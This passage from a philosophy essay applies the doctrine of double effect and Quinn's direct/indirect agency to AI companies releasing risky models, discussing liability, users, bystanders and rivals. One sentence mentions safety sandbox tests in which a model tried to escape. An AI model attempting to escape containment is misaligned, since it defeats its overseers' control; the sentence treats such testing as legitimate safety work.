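A different firm might rely on not having to pay the full cost of a catastrophe. Suppose courts would award $10 million for each death. A million deaths would then cost $10 trillion, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of them would cost $10 billion on average. A firm that expected to make $5 billion from the release would lose money on average if it had to pay in full. But a company can't pay more than it has. If this one is worth $1 trillion, victims' families would go without most of the money, the firm's average bill would fall to $1 billion, and the release would be profitable.

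This firm is like the bank. It doesn't want a catastrophe and would prefer a safe model, but it needs other people to bear most of the losses if a catastrophe happens. One test is whether it would still release the model if it had to pay $10 billion for full insurance, supposing anyone would sell it. If it would, it benefits from the limit on what it can pay but isn't relying on it. If it would cancel the release, it is acting because other people will bear the losses, and if it also lobbies for a law that limits its liability, it is acting in order to make them bear the losses.

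Some firms might build a dangerous capability deliberately. Suppose a firm trains a model to break into power grids so that its researchers can learn how to stop such attacks. The project would fail if the model were bad at hacking, so the firm intends to make the model dangerous. But the researchers could learn just as much if the model never left a sealed laboratory, so the danger to the public is a side effect. The researcher with the toxin can't make this argument, because he needs the public to drink the water.

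Testing a model for dangerous behaviour is even further from intending harm. Anthropic's sandbox tests of Mythos 5.2 would have been just as useful if the model had never tried to escape.

The firm can't sell its hacking model and also keep it sealed in a laboratory, and what the firm intends depends on who is buying. Grid operators might want the model to check their own defences, and the firm could make its money from them without anyone ever attacking a grid. But suppose that most of its revenue comes from criminals, who renew their subscriptions only if their attacks succeed. The firm then depends on the damage as the payday lender depends on debt. (Monge and Hsieh discuss a related problem about encryption, which criminals also use.) A firm that sells to anybody could find out whether it depends on the damage by working out how much it would earn without its criminal customers.

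### Can a company intend anything?

A company has no mind of its own, so it is not obvious that it can intend anything. Peter French defends the idea of corporate intention in his article *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He argues that a company has an internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of who decides what and rules for recognising which decisions count as the company's. He imagines three executives deciding whether Gulf Oil should join a uranium cartel. Each may have private reasons for his vote. But if they follow the company's procedures and their decision to join fits its policies, French thinks that Gulf Oil has joined the cartel intentionally and for its own reasons.

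Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a stronger argument in *Group Agency* (2011), showing that a group can't always take its views from a simple majority of its members and stay consistent. Suppose three directors agree that their firm should release a model now only if it is safe enough *and* waiting would lose the market.

| | Is the model safe enough? | Would waiting lose the market? | Release it now? |
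|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two questions separately and follows the results, the company releases the model, even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't. Adding up what the directors want therefore doesn't reveal this company's plan.

Critics think this shows only that companies have procedures. Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that an action is intentional only when the mind that forms the intention also directly controls the body that carries it out. A company has no body, and people do everything it does. On this view, talk about what a company intends is at best a convenient way of talking about people.

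Whether a company can have intentions matters a great deal for deciding whom to blame, but less for finding out whether a danger is a side effect. A company's plan has steps, and even if the company has no mind, one can ask which steps would fail without the harm. If Velasquez is right that companies have no intentions of their own, one can apply the same test to what the executives who approved the plan intended.

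Memos and board papers can help show whether a firm intended a danger or only foresaw it, but they are easy to misread. A memo that estimates the chance of a catastrophe shows only that the firm foresaw it. A memo that recommends releasing the model before the test results arrive is more revealing, because it describes something the plan relies on. So is a financial forecast that makes sense only if the firm never pays for the damage. The options the board rejected are also useful evidence. If it turned down a safer plan that would have made as much money just as quickly, the danger itself may have appealed to the board, although carelessness is a more likely explanation.

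A firm's conduct is evidence of its intentions, as its documents are. Anscombe thought that anyone who wants to understand intention should start with what people actually do instead of searching their minds. Speaks doubts that this tells us what an intention *is*. Scientists learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device, but electrons don't depend on the blips. Conduct is still good evidence of intentions, just as the blips are good evidence of electrons. It may be better evidence than a company's official explanation, which its lawyers have usually reviewed. It may even be better than a sincere explanation, since Speaks also notes that people who deceive themselves can be wrong about why they act.

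A firm can't settle whether the danger is part of its plan with a mission statement. Anscombe argued that an intention can't be a conscious event such as saying to oneself "I hereby intend to be honest", because someone could say the same words as a joke. A firm that announces an intention to benefit humanity may well mean it, but one has to look at its plans to find out.

### Can a firm redescribe its aims?

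A firm that wants to escape blame might describe its aims in a way that leaves out the harm. Alexander Pruss gives an extreme example in *Plans and their Accomplishment*. On a magnate's instructions, you sneak into his zoo at night to kill the first mammal you see, which turns out to be the zookeeper. When the police charge you with murder, you say that you intended only to kill a mammal.

Most attempts to pass off an intended harm as a side effect are easier to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man who kills an enemy he suspects of plotting against him. The killer could say that he intended only to make himself safe, but that describes his end and leaves out his means. If asked how he meant to make himself safe, he would have to admit that he meant to do it by killing his enemy. A firm that claimed to be building its hacking model purely to advance science would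 similarly have to admit that it meant to do so by building a model that can hack.

Another trick is to define the end too narrowly. Liao accuses Kamm of this in a case about a runaway trolley heading for five people. You can turn it onto a side track that loops back to the five, but it will stop before it reaches them only because it will hit and kill someone standing on the loop. Kamm thinks that you turn the trolley to stop it hitting the five from the front, and that you don't intend it to hit the one. Liao replies that nobody would have such an odd aim. You want the trolley not to hit the five at all, and for that you need it to hit the one. A bank that claimed to aim only at profits from winning bets would make the same mistake. It has to decide before it knows whether it will win, so it wants a bet that is worth making in advance, and the taxpayers make the bet worth making.

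Pruss's killer is a harder case, because his plan would have worked just as well if he had met a zebra. This is a form of the closeness problem, and the test of whether the plan fails can't solve it alone. But a firm planning an ordinary release doesn't need the killer's excuse, because it can release a model without killing anyone, whereas shooting the mammal in front of him was the same act as shooting the zookeeper. Such a firm is telling the truth when it says that it is aiming at profit and not at mass death. Like the killer, critics who say that it intends a catastrophe because it knows that one is possible are redescribing what was intended.

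The harder disputes are likely to be about capabilities. A firm may say that it meant to build a model that was good at biology, and that the ability to design a pathogen came with it. This could well be true. The dangerous ability is a side effect if a model that was just as good at biology but useless for making weapons would have served the firm equally well. But if the firm's engineers rewarded the model for that ability during training, or its salespeople promised it to customers, the firm built it on purpose.

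## Does an AI firm use the people it endangers?

On a strict enough definition of intention, even the terror bomber doesn't intend to kill anyone. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out in 1981 that the bomber only needs the civilians to *seem* dead until the enemy surrenders. If they came back to life after the war, his plan would still have worked. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan 1994) gives a more realistic version, in which the civilians hide in deep shelters until the war is over. If the terror bomber passes a test of whether any step of his plan requires the harm, it doesn't mean much that an AI firm passes it too.

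### The closeness problem

Defenders of the doctrine usually reply that killing the civilians is so close to making them seem dead that the bomber must count as intending both. They then have to say how close is close enough. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote an example from Philippa Foot in which a fat man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of explorers behind him as the water rises. The explorers have a stick of dynamite, and might argue that they don't intend to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Foot found this argument ridiculous, but she admitted that defenders of the doctrine would have trouble saying where the line falls.

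The doctrine of double effect forbids very little without a line between intended and merely foreseen harm. Stuchlik (2021), who defends the doctrine, explains in *The Closeness Problem* that people's intentions can be so narrow that they hardly ever need to intend a harm.

A generous standard of closeness, by contrast, counts too many harms as intended. McMahan imagines someone whose only defence against a murderous attacker is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas think he may fire, because he intends only to stop the attacker. But if killing civilians is close enough to making them seem dead to count as intended, then burning the attacker to death is presumably close enough to stopping him, and the defender intends to kill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has emerged.

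### Quinn's answer

The philosopher Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to do without closeness by asking whether someone deliberately involves the people who suffer a harm, rather than whether he intends the harm. In *direct agency*, harm comes to people at least partly because the agent involves them in something so that their involvement will further his purpose. In *indirect agency*, either the agent intends no such involvement for the victims, or the involvement he intends doesn't contribute to the harm.

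The terror bomber may not need the civilians to be dead, but he does need his bombs to hit them, which kills them, so he harms them by direct agency. The tactical bomber's plan doesn't involve the people who live near the factory, so his agency is indirect. Agency can be direct even when the harm itself is neither intended nor useful. If the toxin in the previous section made people ill, the researcher would have harmed them by direct agency, even though he hoped they would stay well.

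Quinn also considered a case he attributed to David Lewis. A bomber knows that the enemy's leaders will watch from far away and surrender when they see explosions over the city. They will see the explosions an instant before anyone below dies, so the bomber doesn't need his bombs to physically affect the civilians. Quinn still counted this as direct agency, because the bomber needs his bombs to explode above the civilians.

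His second pair of cases is about doctors facing a deadly disease without enough resources to treat everyone properly. In one hospital, the doctors treat the patients who are easiest to cure, because that makes the best use of what they have, and leave the stubborn cases untreated. In the other, the doctors leave the stubborn cases untreated as part of a crash research programme to learn more about the disease. The same patients go without treatment in both hospitals. If those patients found drugs somewhere else, the doctors in the first hospital would be delighted, but the doctors in the second would lose their experiment.

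The doctors' cases are more useful than the bombers' for thinking about companies. Nobody in either hospital wants a patient to die, and the research might save many lives. The only difference is that the second group of doctors needs its patients to be in danger.

The third pair concerns pregnancy. One surgeon removes a woman's cancerous uterus, foreseeing that her fetus will die. Another crushes the skull of a fetus during a delivery that would otherwise kill the mother. The second surgeon's agency is direct because he deliberately does something to the fetus, but he is removing an obstacle and doesn't benefit from the fetus's presence the way the researchers benefit from their patients. *Nonresponsible Killers* (2018) quotes Quinn on this difference between exploiting a victim and eliminating one. Both count as harming someone as a means, but Quinn suggested that exploiting people might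 be harder to justify.

Quinn bases his concern with direct agency on Kant's idea that people are not merely tools for others to use. On this view, if serving a goal would take away someone's life, bodily integrity or freedom, she should normally serve it only voluntarily. Someone who harms by direct agency treats his victims "as if they were then and there for his purposes". Quinn argues that if the civilians had good bomb shelters, the terror bomber would need them to agree to stay outside, while the tactical bomber would have no reason to want them there.

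According to McMahan, Quinn thought that direct agency strengthens a right that people already have. Harming people by using them therefore requires a stronger justification, but the standard for other harms stays the same. If a pilot's raid involves only indirect agency, he doesn't need that stronger justification, but he must still justify overriding the ordinary right not to be killed.

### Jack, Bill and Mary

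Fischer and colleagues think that Quinn's definitions put people in the wrong categories. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library, but Sam is in the way. Jack makes up a story about music at the coffeehouse to get Sam to leave, knowing that drunk drivers are racing on the road there and that Sam will die. Sam drives off, and one of the drunk drivers kills him. By Quinn's definition this is direct agency, since Jack deliberately sent Sam down that road to get him out of the library. Fischer and colleagues think that Jack is more like the tactical bomber, because Sam's death does nothing to help him.

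Bill, who hates Sam, drives to the coffeehouse car park to run him over. Bill's flashy car distracts Sam so much that he swerves into the path of a truck and dies. What Bill intended for Sam never happened, so it can't have contributed to Sam's death, and the definition therefore classifies Bill's agency as indirect. It gives the same lenient classification to a terror bomber who aims at a school and hits a hospital by mistake.

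The complaint about Jack isn't very persuasive. The tactical bomber doesn't put anybody near the factory, whereas Jack sends a man who trusts him down a road where he expects the man to die, because it suits Jack to have him gone. That looks a lot like eliminating an obstacle. The complaint about Bill is much stronger, since a would-be murderer shouldn't benefit from bad aim.

McMahan, who calls his paper a friendly revision, fixes this by looking at what an agent intends to do to people instead of what actually happens. On his version, agency is direct if the agent intends an effect on someone that is bad for her, or that the agent believes will be enough, in the circumstances, to cause her significant harm or make it highly probable. Bill and the bomber who misses both meet this condition.

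Fischer and colleagues' best cases involve a bomb in a library, next to some valuable books. In one, you ask Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to fetch the box it is in. She carries it away from the books and it kills her. In another, Mary is working at the far end of the library, and you carry the box to her table, leave it there and run. You use Mary in the first case but not in the second, where the books would be just as safe if she had gone home. Quinn's view therefore seems to imply that leaving the bomb beside her is easier to justify than sending her to fetch it, and hardly anyone would agree.

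This is partly because no book is worth Mary's life. Both actions are outrageous, which makes any difference between them hard to notice. Suppose instead that the bomb would kill five people and you have no time to warn anyone. Many people would accept pushing it to Mary's end of the room, as they accept turning a runaway trolley towards one person to save five. Sending her in to carry it out, without telling her what it is, seems worse. So the cases don't refute Quinn's distinction, but they show that it matters little when the reason for acting is bad.

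Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless avoid the problem in another way. In *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014), they compare direct with indirect agency only where someone must suffer harm to achieve a good and no lesser harm would do. Neither library case qualifies, because Fischer and colleagues say that you could have used a robot to fetch the box, and that you could have told Mary to leave before you put it on her table. Under Nelkin and Rickless's version of the doctrine, a firm that has a safer way of getting the same benefits can't defend itself by saying that its agency is indirect.

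### When using people is allowed

Quinn's definition of direct agency covers much harmless or necessary behaviour. A court that summons someone for jury duty deliberately involves her and restricts her liberty. A company competing for customers may deliberately do things to its rivals that hurt them. Quinn therefore held that direct agency makes an action worse only if the action would violate a right anyway.

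McMahan argues that this excuses some people with bad motives. In one case, you ask your wealthy uncle to go out in a storm and close your car windows, hoping that lightning will strike him so that you can inherit his money. The chance is one in a million, but lightning does strike him. Asking him violates none of his rights, since the request would have been fine if you had only wanted the windows closed. In another case, a passer-by decides not to give first aid to an accident victim because two of her friends need his organs. The aid would be slightly risky for her, and McMahan thinks the victim has no right to it. But leaving him because she wants his organs is still worse than leaving him because she fears infection.

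Nelkin and Rickless propose in *Three Cheers for Double Effect* that people have an independent right in such cases, which, unlike Quinn's, doesn't depend on the violation of some other right. McMahan instead lets certain facts cancel the objection to direct agency, such as the juror's duty to serve or the implicit agreement of market competitors to some rough treatment. Consent can cancel the objection too, which matters a good deal for companies because much of what they do to people happens under a contract.

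Consent also helps with a case from Shelly Kagan, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A soldier throws himself on a grenade to shield his friends. Under the traditional doctrine, his act can be admired because he only foresees his death. But if somebody else shoved him onto the grenade, everyone would say that the shover intended the harm as a means, and Kagan thinks the same must be true when the soldier jumps. Quinn's account also classes the soldier's agency as direct, so it can't explain why his action is permissible. An older edition of the encyclopedia suggests that this may not be a serious problem, because the doctrine is easier to defend if it covers fewer cases. One can simply say that only the soldier who jumps has consented.

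The Kantian part of the theory is harder to defend. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, objects that people can act permissibly for the very reasons Quinn finds offensive. A firm might give a hospital free software purely because grateful patients make good advertising. It would be treating the patients as material for its purposes, but the gift would still be permissible. Fischer and colleagues add that if lack of consent is the problem, it is equally a problem for the people next to the munitions factory, who didn't consent either. They also suggest that leaving the bomb next to Mary is so objectionable partly because her death serves no purpose.

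These objections make it doubtful that using people is the main thing wrong with harming them, but it may still be an additional wrong. The patients in the research hospital have a complaint that the other hospital's patients lack, even if both groups have serious complaints.

### Whom does an AI firm involve?

Quinn's examples come from war and medicine, but his two questions apply to anyone an AI firm affects. Does the firm involve this person for its own purpose, and does that involvement contribute to the harm? His remark about bomb shelters suggests a way to answer the first. Suppose everyone had a button that stopped a firm's models from helping or hurting them in any way. The firm is involving a person if it would lose something it was counting on when that person pressed the button, but not if it would only be relieved.

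A farmer who has never used a chatbot dies in a pandemic that a terrorist started with a model's help. The firm had no plans for him, and it would have been glad if he had pressed his button, because his death does it no good and may do it a lot of damage. Its agency towards him is therefore indirect. The same is true of almost everyone who might die in the standard case, in which a profitable release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people.

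A firm can start using bystanders even if it has no dealings with them. Suppose its model finds a serious flaw in the software of a hospital that isn't a customer, and the firm keeps quiet because an attack would persuade other hospitals to buy its security products. This is similar to McMahan's case of the passer-by and the organs. It may be unclear whether the hospital had a right to be told about the flaw, but its patients are no longer just bystanders, because the firm's sales plan relies on an attack that could harm them.

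Users are different because the firm wants them to use the model and earns money when they do. If a man dies after following a chatbot's bad medical advice, his use of the chatbot contributed to his death. So an AI firm, like a ladder company, can harm its customers by direct agency in the ordinary course of business. The ladder company's defence is that its customers agreed to use a ladder and knew they could fall.

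An AI firm can appeal to its customers' consent only for dangers that they know about. If Mary agrees to fetch a box without knowing that it contains a bomb, she hasn't agreed to the danger. Likewise, a customer who agrees to a chatbot's terms hasn't accepted a danger that the firm has discovered and kept secret. Disclosing the danger in a technical document of several hundred pages is better than hiding it, but hardly any customers will read the document.

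Firms also learn from what goes wrong when people use their models. The two hospitals are a good guide to when this is acceptable. Suppose a firm has too few engineers to fix every fault at once, so it starts with the faults that hurt the most people. Some users will suffer from the ones it hasn't reached. Its agency towards them may still be direct, because it wants them as customers, but it isn't leaving the faults in place *in order to* use them. Now suppose the firm can fix a fault that makes its model encourage people to stop taking their medication, but leaves it in place for half of its users to measure how many obey. This firm is doing what the research doctors did. Putting the results to good use would not excuse it unless the users had agreed to take part.

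People whose work goes into a model are also necessary to the firm's plan. An illustrator whose pictures helped train an image generator may lose commissions to it. Because her involvement contributes to the harm, she has a complaint that an illustrator who lost as much work, but whose pictures the firm never used, doesn't have. On Quinn's view, her complaint counts only if the firm violated her rights, and people fiercely dispute whether training on someone's work without permission is a violation. Workers who read violent or abusive text all day so that a model can learn to avoid it are a clearer case, because the firm needs them to read the material that may damage them. Their pay and their agreement may justify this if they knew what the job was like and could afford to refuse it.

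Quinn's wording gives a strange result when training data contributes to a catastrophe. Suppose that a virologist's papers help teach a model about viruses, and that she and her neighbour both die in the resulting pandemic. Her death resulted partly from the firm's deliberate use of her work, so the firm seems to have killed her by direct agency and her neighbour by indirect agency. But it would be bizarre to say that her death was harder to justify than his. McMahan's version gives a better answer. The firm didn't believe that training on her papers would be enough to kill her or to make her death likely, so she was a bystander to the pandemic, no matter how much her research contributed to it.

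The last group is the firm's rivals. A firm that releases a better model to win a competitor's customers has the competitor in mind, and if it means to drive the competitor out, it is eliminating an obstacle. But nobody has a right to keep their customers, and companies accept this when they enter a market. They accept that they may lose money, but they don't agree to be sabotaged. Nor does working in the same industry mean that a rival's employees have agreed to die in a pandemic.

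### Is release an experiment on the public?

Critics often say that AI firms are experimenting on the public without its consent. In one sense the firms plainly are, since they release models without knowing everything that will happen and then watch the results, but in that sense anyone who opens a restaurant is also running an experiment. The more serious charge is that firms are like the researcher with the toxin, who learns nothing unless people are exposed to the risk.

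The usual defence is that gradual release is safer. Developers can't anticipate in a laboratory everything that millions of people will do with a model. If they release each system as soon as it is ready, they can learn from small failures before the systems become powerful enough to cause large ones, and governments and the public get time to adjust. OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment. Building in secret and then releasing something far more powerful all at once does sound worse.

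This is a good argument for learning about small, reversible failures but a weak one about catastrophes, because the harm would already be happening by the time anyone learned from it. The comparison with medicine also favors AI firms less than it seems to. A drug company starts with a few dozen volunteers and gives the drug to more people only if the volunteers stay well. An AI firm may make its models more powerful gradually and still release each one to millions of people within days.

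Whether a release is an experiment in the toxin researcher's sense depends on why the firm releases the model. One test is whether the firm would still release it if it already knew everything the release would teach it. The firm in the standard case would, because it is after the profit, and anything it learns is a bonus. A firm that releases a model only to find out whether criminals can do serious damage with it needs the public to be exposed to get its answer, and would have no reason to release the model if it already knew.

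Such a firm can't excuse itself by saying that it would have preferred a perfect simulation, since the researcher would have preferred one too. Pointing out that the risk was small wouldn't help much either. McMahan counts exposure to a risk as bad in itself, so on his version deliberately exposing someone is direct agency even at odds of one in a million, as in the case of the uncle and the lightning. On the same version, there is no special objection to a firm that is only selling a product and exposes people to that risk as a by-product. The experimenting firm therefore needs either people's consent or a much stronger justification than the firm in the standard case. It could get consent from users who volunteered, but not from the farmer, who can't withdraw from a pandemic.

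A firm that releases models to give society time to adjust is deliberately involving the whole public in its plan, because it wants people to get used to AI, argue about it and pass laws. But these activities don't kill anybody. If a terrorist then uses the model, the attack harms the public, not the involvement the firm intended, so the firm's agency is still indirect. The exception would be a firm that hoped for a minor disaster to frighten governments into acting. The victims would then serve its purpose in the worst way, by being harmed, even if the firm sincerely wanted better laws.

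### If most of the victims are bystanders

An AI catastrophe would mostly kill people the firm had never involved in anything. An ordinary commercial release is indirect agency towards them, so the special objection to using people doesn't apply in their case. The claim that AI firms treat humanity as guinea pigs is true of some possible firms and some of their users, but not of the standard case.

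If direct agency adds to the force of people's rights, then those rights keep their ordinary force when a firm endangers people without using them. Fischer and colleagues describe the right you violate in the library case as Mary's right not to face a substantial risk of death without being told about it. She has that right whether you send her to fetch the bomb or leave it on her table. The farmer has it too, but it is a further question whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, spread across the whole world, is a *substantial* risk to him.

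Bystanders are also worse off than users in ways that Quinn's distinction between direct and indirect agency doesn't capture. Suppose that a firm can build its model in two ways, which are equally likely to fail. A failure of the first version would kill 1,000 users, and a failure of the second would kill 1,000 strangers. Under Quinn's distinction alone, the second version is easier to justify, because the firm doesn't involve the strangers for any purpose. But the users get something from the model, can read the warnings, and can stop using it, while the strangers can do nothing to protect themselves and may get nothing in return. It would be perverse for a firm to choose the second version on the grounds that it doesn't use anyone.

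## Does intention decide what a firm is permitted to do?

Suppose two firms release the same AI model with the same safeguards. Each release carries the standard case's 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths, and hospitals will use either model to develop the same new cures. The medical firm's directors want the cures, while the profit firm's directors know the cures will follow but want only the money. Neither firm intends anyone to die. Could the medical firm's release be permissible and the profit firm's wrong?

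Many philosophers would say no, because they think intentions don't affect what people may do. If they are right, the doctrine of double effect is mistaken, however well its defenders distinguish means from side effects. McMahan (2009) defends the doctrine in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, but concedes that it has probably gone from the consensus among moral philosophers to a minority view in about forty years. Between 2000 and 2007, when he was an editor of the journal *Ethics*, junior philosophers sent him papers that dismissed the doctrine in a footnote.

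### Thomson's pilot

Judith Jarvis Thomson, an influential critic of the doctrine, set out her main argument in a 1991 paper on self-defence. A pilot asks whether he may bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. The raid would help win a just war but would also kill the children. Thomson imagines telling him that he may drop the bombs if he intends to destroy the facility, but not if he intends to kill the children and terrify the enemy. "What a queer performance this would be!" she writes. She thinks the pilot should look at the situation, including how much the facility matters and how many children will die, rather than at his own intentions.

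T. M. Scanlon gives a similar example in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000). Suppose you are the prime minister, and a commander describes a raid that would destroy a munitions plant, kill some of the people nearby and probably weaken public support for the war. To decide whether to allow it, you would want to know about the plant and the people, but you wouldn't tell him that the answer depends on which of these results he was hoping for.

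Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can reject the doctrine more quickly, because the two firms' releases have the same results and so neither can be worse. But Thomson's argument doesn't depend on consequentialism, and she wasn't a consequentialist. She thought killing is often worse than letting die, even when the results are the same. Scanlon isn't a consequentialist either. He thinks an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and people can reasonably object to a principle that produces the best results overall.

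Thomson suspects that people accept the doctrine because they confuse whether an act is permissible with whether the person doing it is bad. She imagines a doctor whose patient is dying in great pain and wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also kill him. The doctor dislikes him and gives him the drug with relish. Her motive is nasty, but it doesn't follow that giving him the drug is impermissible, or, as Scanlon puts it, that he should have to wait for a doctor with better intentions. Similarly, if a child needed one of the profit firm's cures, it would be strange to make her wait until the directors had better motives.

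This explanation of the doctrine's appeal is less convincing than the argument about the pilot. Delaney (2015), in *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, points out that a tactical bomber may be delighted that civilians will die, while a terror bomber may be miserable about killing them. The miserable terror bomber may well be the better man, but Delaney still thinks he does something worse. People who share this judgment aren't simply mistaking a bad person for a bad act.

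McMahan replies directly to the charge about looking inward. Someone who wants to act permissibly usually has no settled intention until she has worked out whether she may act, so she has nothing to inspect yet. A terror bomber who asks for advice, however, already has a plan, and he might want to know whether he may carry it out for the reason he has. McMahan would tell him that he may not, because terrorising the enemy does not justify killing children.

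The reply works better for companies than for pilots. A board usually votes on a plan, so directors can learn what their firm intends by reading the plan instead of examining their own motives. But a plan also describes what the firm will do next, and Thomson could say that the board should worry about those actions rather than the intention.

### Doing the right thing for a bad reason

In another of Thomson's examples, Alfred wants his sick wife dead and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks he is surely permitted to give it to her. If his intention made this wrong, morality would forbid him from saving her life.

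McMahan answers that Alfred may give his wife the cure, and may even be required to, but may not give it to her in order to kill her. But Alfred can't have a good reason to give it to her while he thinks it is poison. McMahan attributes this difficulty to an ambiguity in "permissible", which can mean permissible given the facts, given the available evidence, or given what the person believes. Alfred should give her the cure given the facts, but he is attempting murder given what he believes. This seems right, and it weakens the example as an objection to the doctrine, because much of the example's force comes from Alfred's mistake.

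Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, gives an example that involves no mistake. A woman saves the life of a man she hates, only because his heir is her political opponent and would spend the inheritance on campaigning. Saving him is plainly permissible. It's no use telling her to save him out of kindness, because in Scanlon's view people can't choose what to see as a reason.

McMahan replies that the doctrine doesn't require her to act for the best reason, only to avoid wrongful ones, and wanting an opponent to have less money to spend isn't wrongful. In the same way, people may refrain from stealing solely because they are afraid of prison. This is a good reply. Wanting money isn't admirable, but it isn't wrongful in itself, so a defender of double effect doesn't have to condemn the profit firm.

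McMahan also rejects the idea that permissibility applies only to what people can choose. A man might be able to save a stranger easily but gain nothing by it and not care whether she lives. If her need is the only reason to save her, and he can't choose to see it as a reason, then on Scanlon's view he apparently has no duty to save her. That can't be right, because we expect him to think harder about her situation.

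A harder problem arises when someone's only motive for doing a necessary thing is wrongful. According to *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, Scanlon objects that the doctrine's defenders must tell such a person not to do what she is obliged to do. Cavanaugh (2016), who sides with Anscombe, finds in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect* that the dispute is partly about whether people can put themselves in moral dilemmas. A man who promises to attend two weddings on the same afternoon will break a promise whatever he does, but the conflict is his own fault. A defender might say that someone whose only motive for a required rescue is malice has likewise left herself without an innocent option.

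Other people should still want her to go ahead, and McMahan accepts this even though he thinks she would be acting wrongly. He imagines a commander who has good reason to attack a military facility beside a hospital and must choose between two pilots. One would aim at the facility but would probably miss. The other would hit it but wants to kill the people in the hospital. McMahan thinks the commander is permitted to send the second pilot. He cares far more about preventing harm than about stopping other people from acting on bad intentions, and he would rather stop 101 people from falling off a cliff by accident than stop a murderer from pushing 100 people off.

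By the same reasoning, a regulator that could license only one AI firm should prefer a greedy firm with excellent engineers to a well-meaning firm that is likely to have an accident. So even on McMahan's view, a firm's good intentions are a poor reason for outsiders to let it take risks.

### The bombers without double effect

If intention isn't what makes terror bombing worse than tactical bombing, the critics need to explain what does. Scanlon begins by distinguishing between using a moral principle to decide what to do and using it to criticise how somebody decided. Suppose you could make money by breaking a promise. If you asked a friend why you shouldn't, she would point to the promise, which is what makes the act wrong. Your greed would be a fault in how you decided.

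On the usual view, an army at war may use deadly force that would otherwise be forbidden, but only for a military objective and within limits on civilian deaths. A munitions plant is a military objective but the people living beside it are not, so a terror raid on them is unjustified whatever the pilot intends. According to Scanlon, a raid that destroys a plant and also demoralises the enemy is permissible only if it would be permissible as a raid on the plant alone.

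Scanlon has a similar explanation for a rescue case. A car carrying medicine to a dying man has broken down, and you could easily restart it. You may leave it if you are needed to restart another car, which is carrying medicine to five people. But suppose the only reason to leave it is that, if the man dies soon, surgeons can use his organs to save five others. Most people think that you must help him. Scanlon thinks this is because the duty to rescue has no exception for the usefulness of someone's organs. Such an exception would treat each person's body as a resource on which everyone has an equal claim, and people could reasonably reject it. He gives this explanation instead of the more natural one, that by leaving the man you would be intending his death.

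On this account, benefits that come *through* people's deaths usually can't justify killing them or leaving them to die. Self-defence is an exception, because someone under attack has a claim not to be killed. Benefits that don't come through people's deaths can count whether or not anyone intended them. The cures would therefore count in favour of both firms' releases, even though the profit firm's directors don't care about them.

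McMahan tries to show that Scanlon's account permits too much. He imagines an enemy that holds regular votes on the war and surrenders automatically if support falls too low. A pilot bombs a district full of innocent civilians who support the war, and the next vote ends it. McMahan argues that a military advantage matters only as a way of winning, so if the advantage can justify killing civilians, it is hard to see why victory can't justify killing them directly. Scanlon could answer that this victory comes from people's deaths, a kind of benefit his account excludes.

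McMahan doubts that a difference in what causes what could matter so much on its own. In his example, a pilot aims at a military facility, but the bombing also kills people in the hospital next door. Horrified by those deaths, the enemy surrenders before the loss of the facility has any effect. Surely this doesn't make the raid worse. The example isn't a problem for Scanlon's test, though, because the raid would have been permissible as an attack on the facility alone.

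McMahan is right, though, that Scanlon needs to say more about why benefits that come through someone's death shouldn't count. Scanlon admits that he has no full defence of this idea, and he finds it awkward to apply to the looping trolley track, where the trolley stops only by hitting someone. His best answer seems to be that people aren't there for others to use. This is close to Quinn's defence of the doctrine, so the two sides may be closer than they sound.

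Some of Scanlon's readers think he chose too easy a target. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, objects that *Moral Dimensions* opens by describing the doctrine as the claim that aiming at an innocent person's death is always wrong, which isn't how most versions put it. Wołk, in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2025), also describes Scanlon's target as a specific, absolutist version. The complaint is fair but does little to protect the doctrine, because if intention mattered even a little to what a pilot may do, he would still have to examine his own intentions to decide whether some borderline raids were permissible.

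### What could the victims complain about?

Frances Kamm sides with Thomson and Scanlon on this question. She thinks that people whom a bomber is permitted to kill can't object that he has the wrong intention, because his intention doesn't affect them. In her view, they have no right to demand that he drop the bombs only for a good reason.

McMahan answers with an example in which a murderer is about to kill an innocent man. You could stop the murderer only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you aren't obliged to. You then realise that surgeons could use the dead man's organs to save several people, but that the murderer might damage them. So you shoot the innocent man yourself, taking care to spare his organs, and the recoil breaks your bones. He dies no sooner than he otherwise would have, but most people think you have violated his right not to be killed.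 It seems that a right can depend on a fact about the killer even when the victim ends up no worse off.

This is a good answer to Kamm, who agrees that killing is often worse than letting die. It is a weaker answer to Thomson, because you don't have to examine your intentions to know that you would be the one firing the gun.

Another reply to Scanlon's challenge is that people judge an act together with its intention. Murphy argues in *The Principle of Double Effect* (2013) that an act without its intention is only a physical movement, which nobody could call right or wrong. Delaney gives the example of murder, which we distinguish from other killings partly by what the killer intended. Ralph Wedgwood also takes up Scanlon's challenge in *Scanlon on double effect* (2011).

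Lillehammer gives the example of a cruel remark. Suppose I tell your friends, in front of you, that the judges of a talent contest threw you out in disgust. It is true, and your friends would have found out eventually, but I say it just to humiliate you. Scanlon might say that the real wrong was exploiting your vulnerability. Lillehammer replies that anyone who understands that I set out to humiliate you already knows why it was wrong and needs no deeper explanation.

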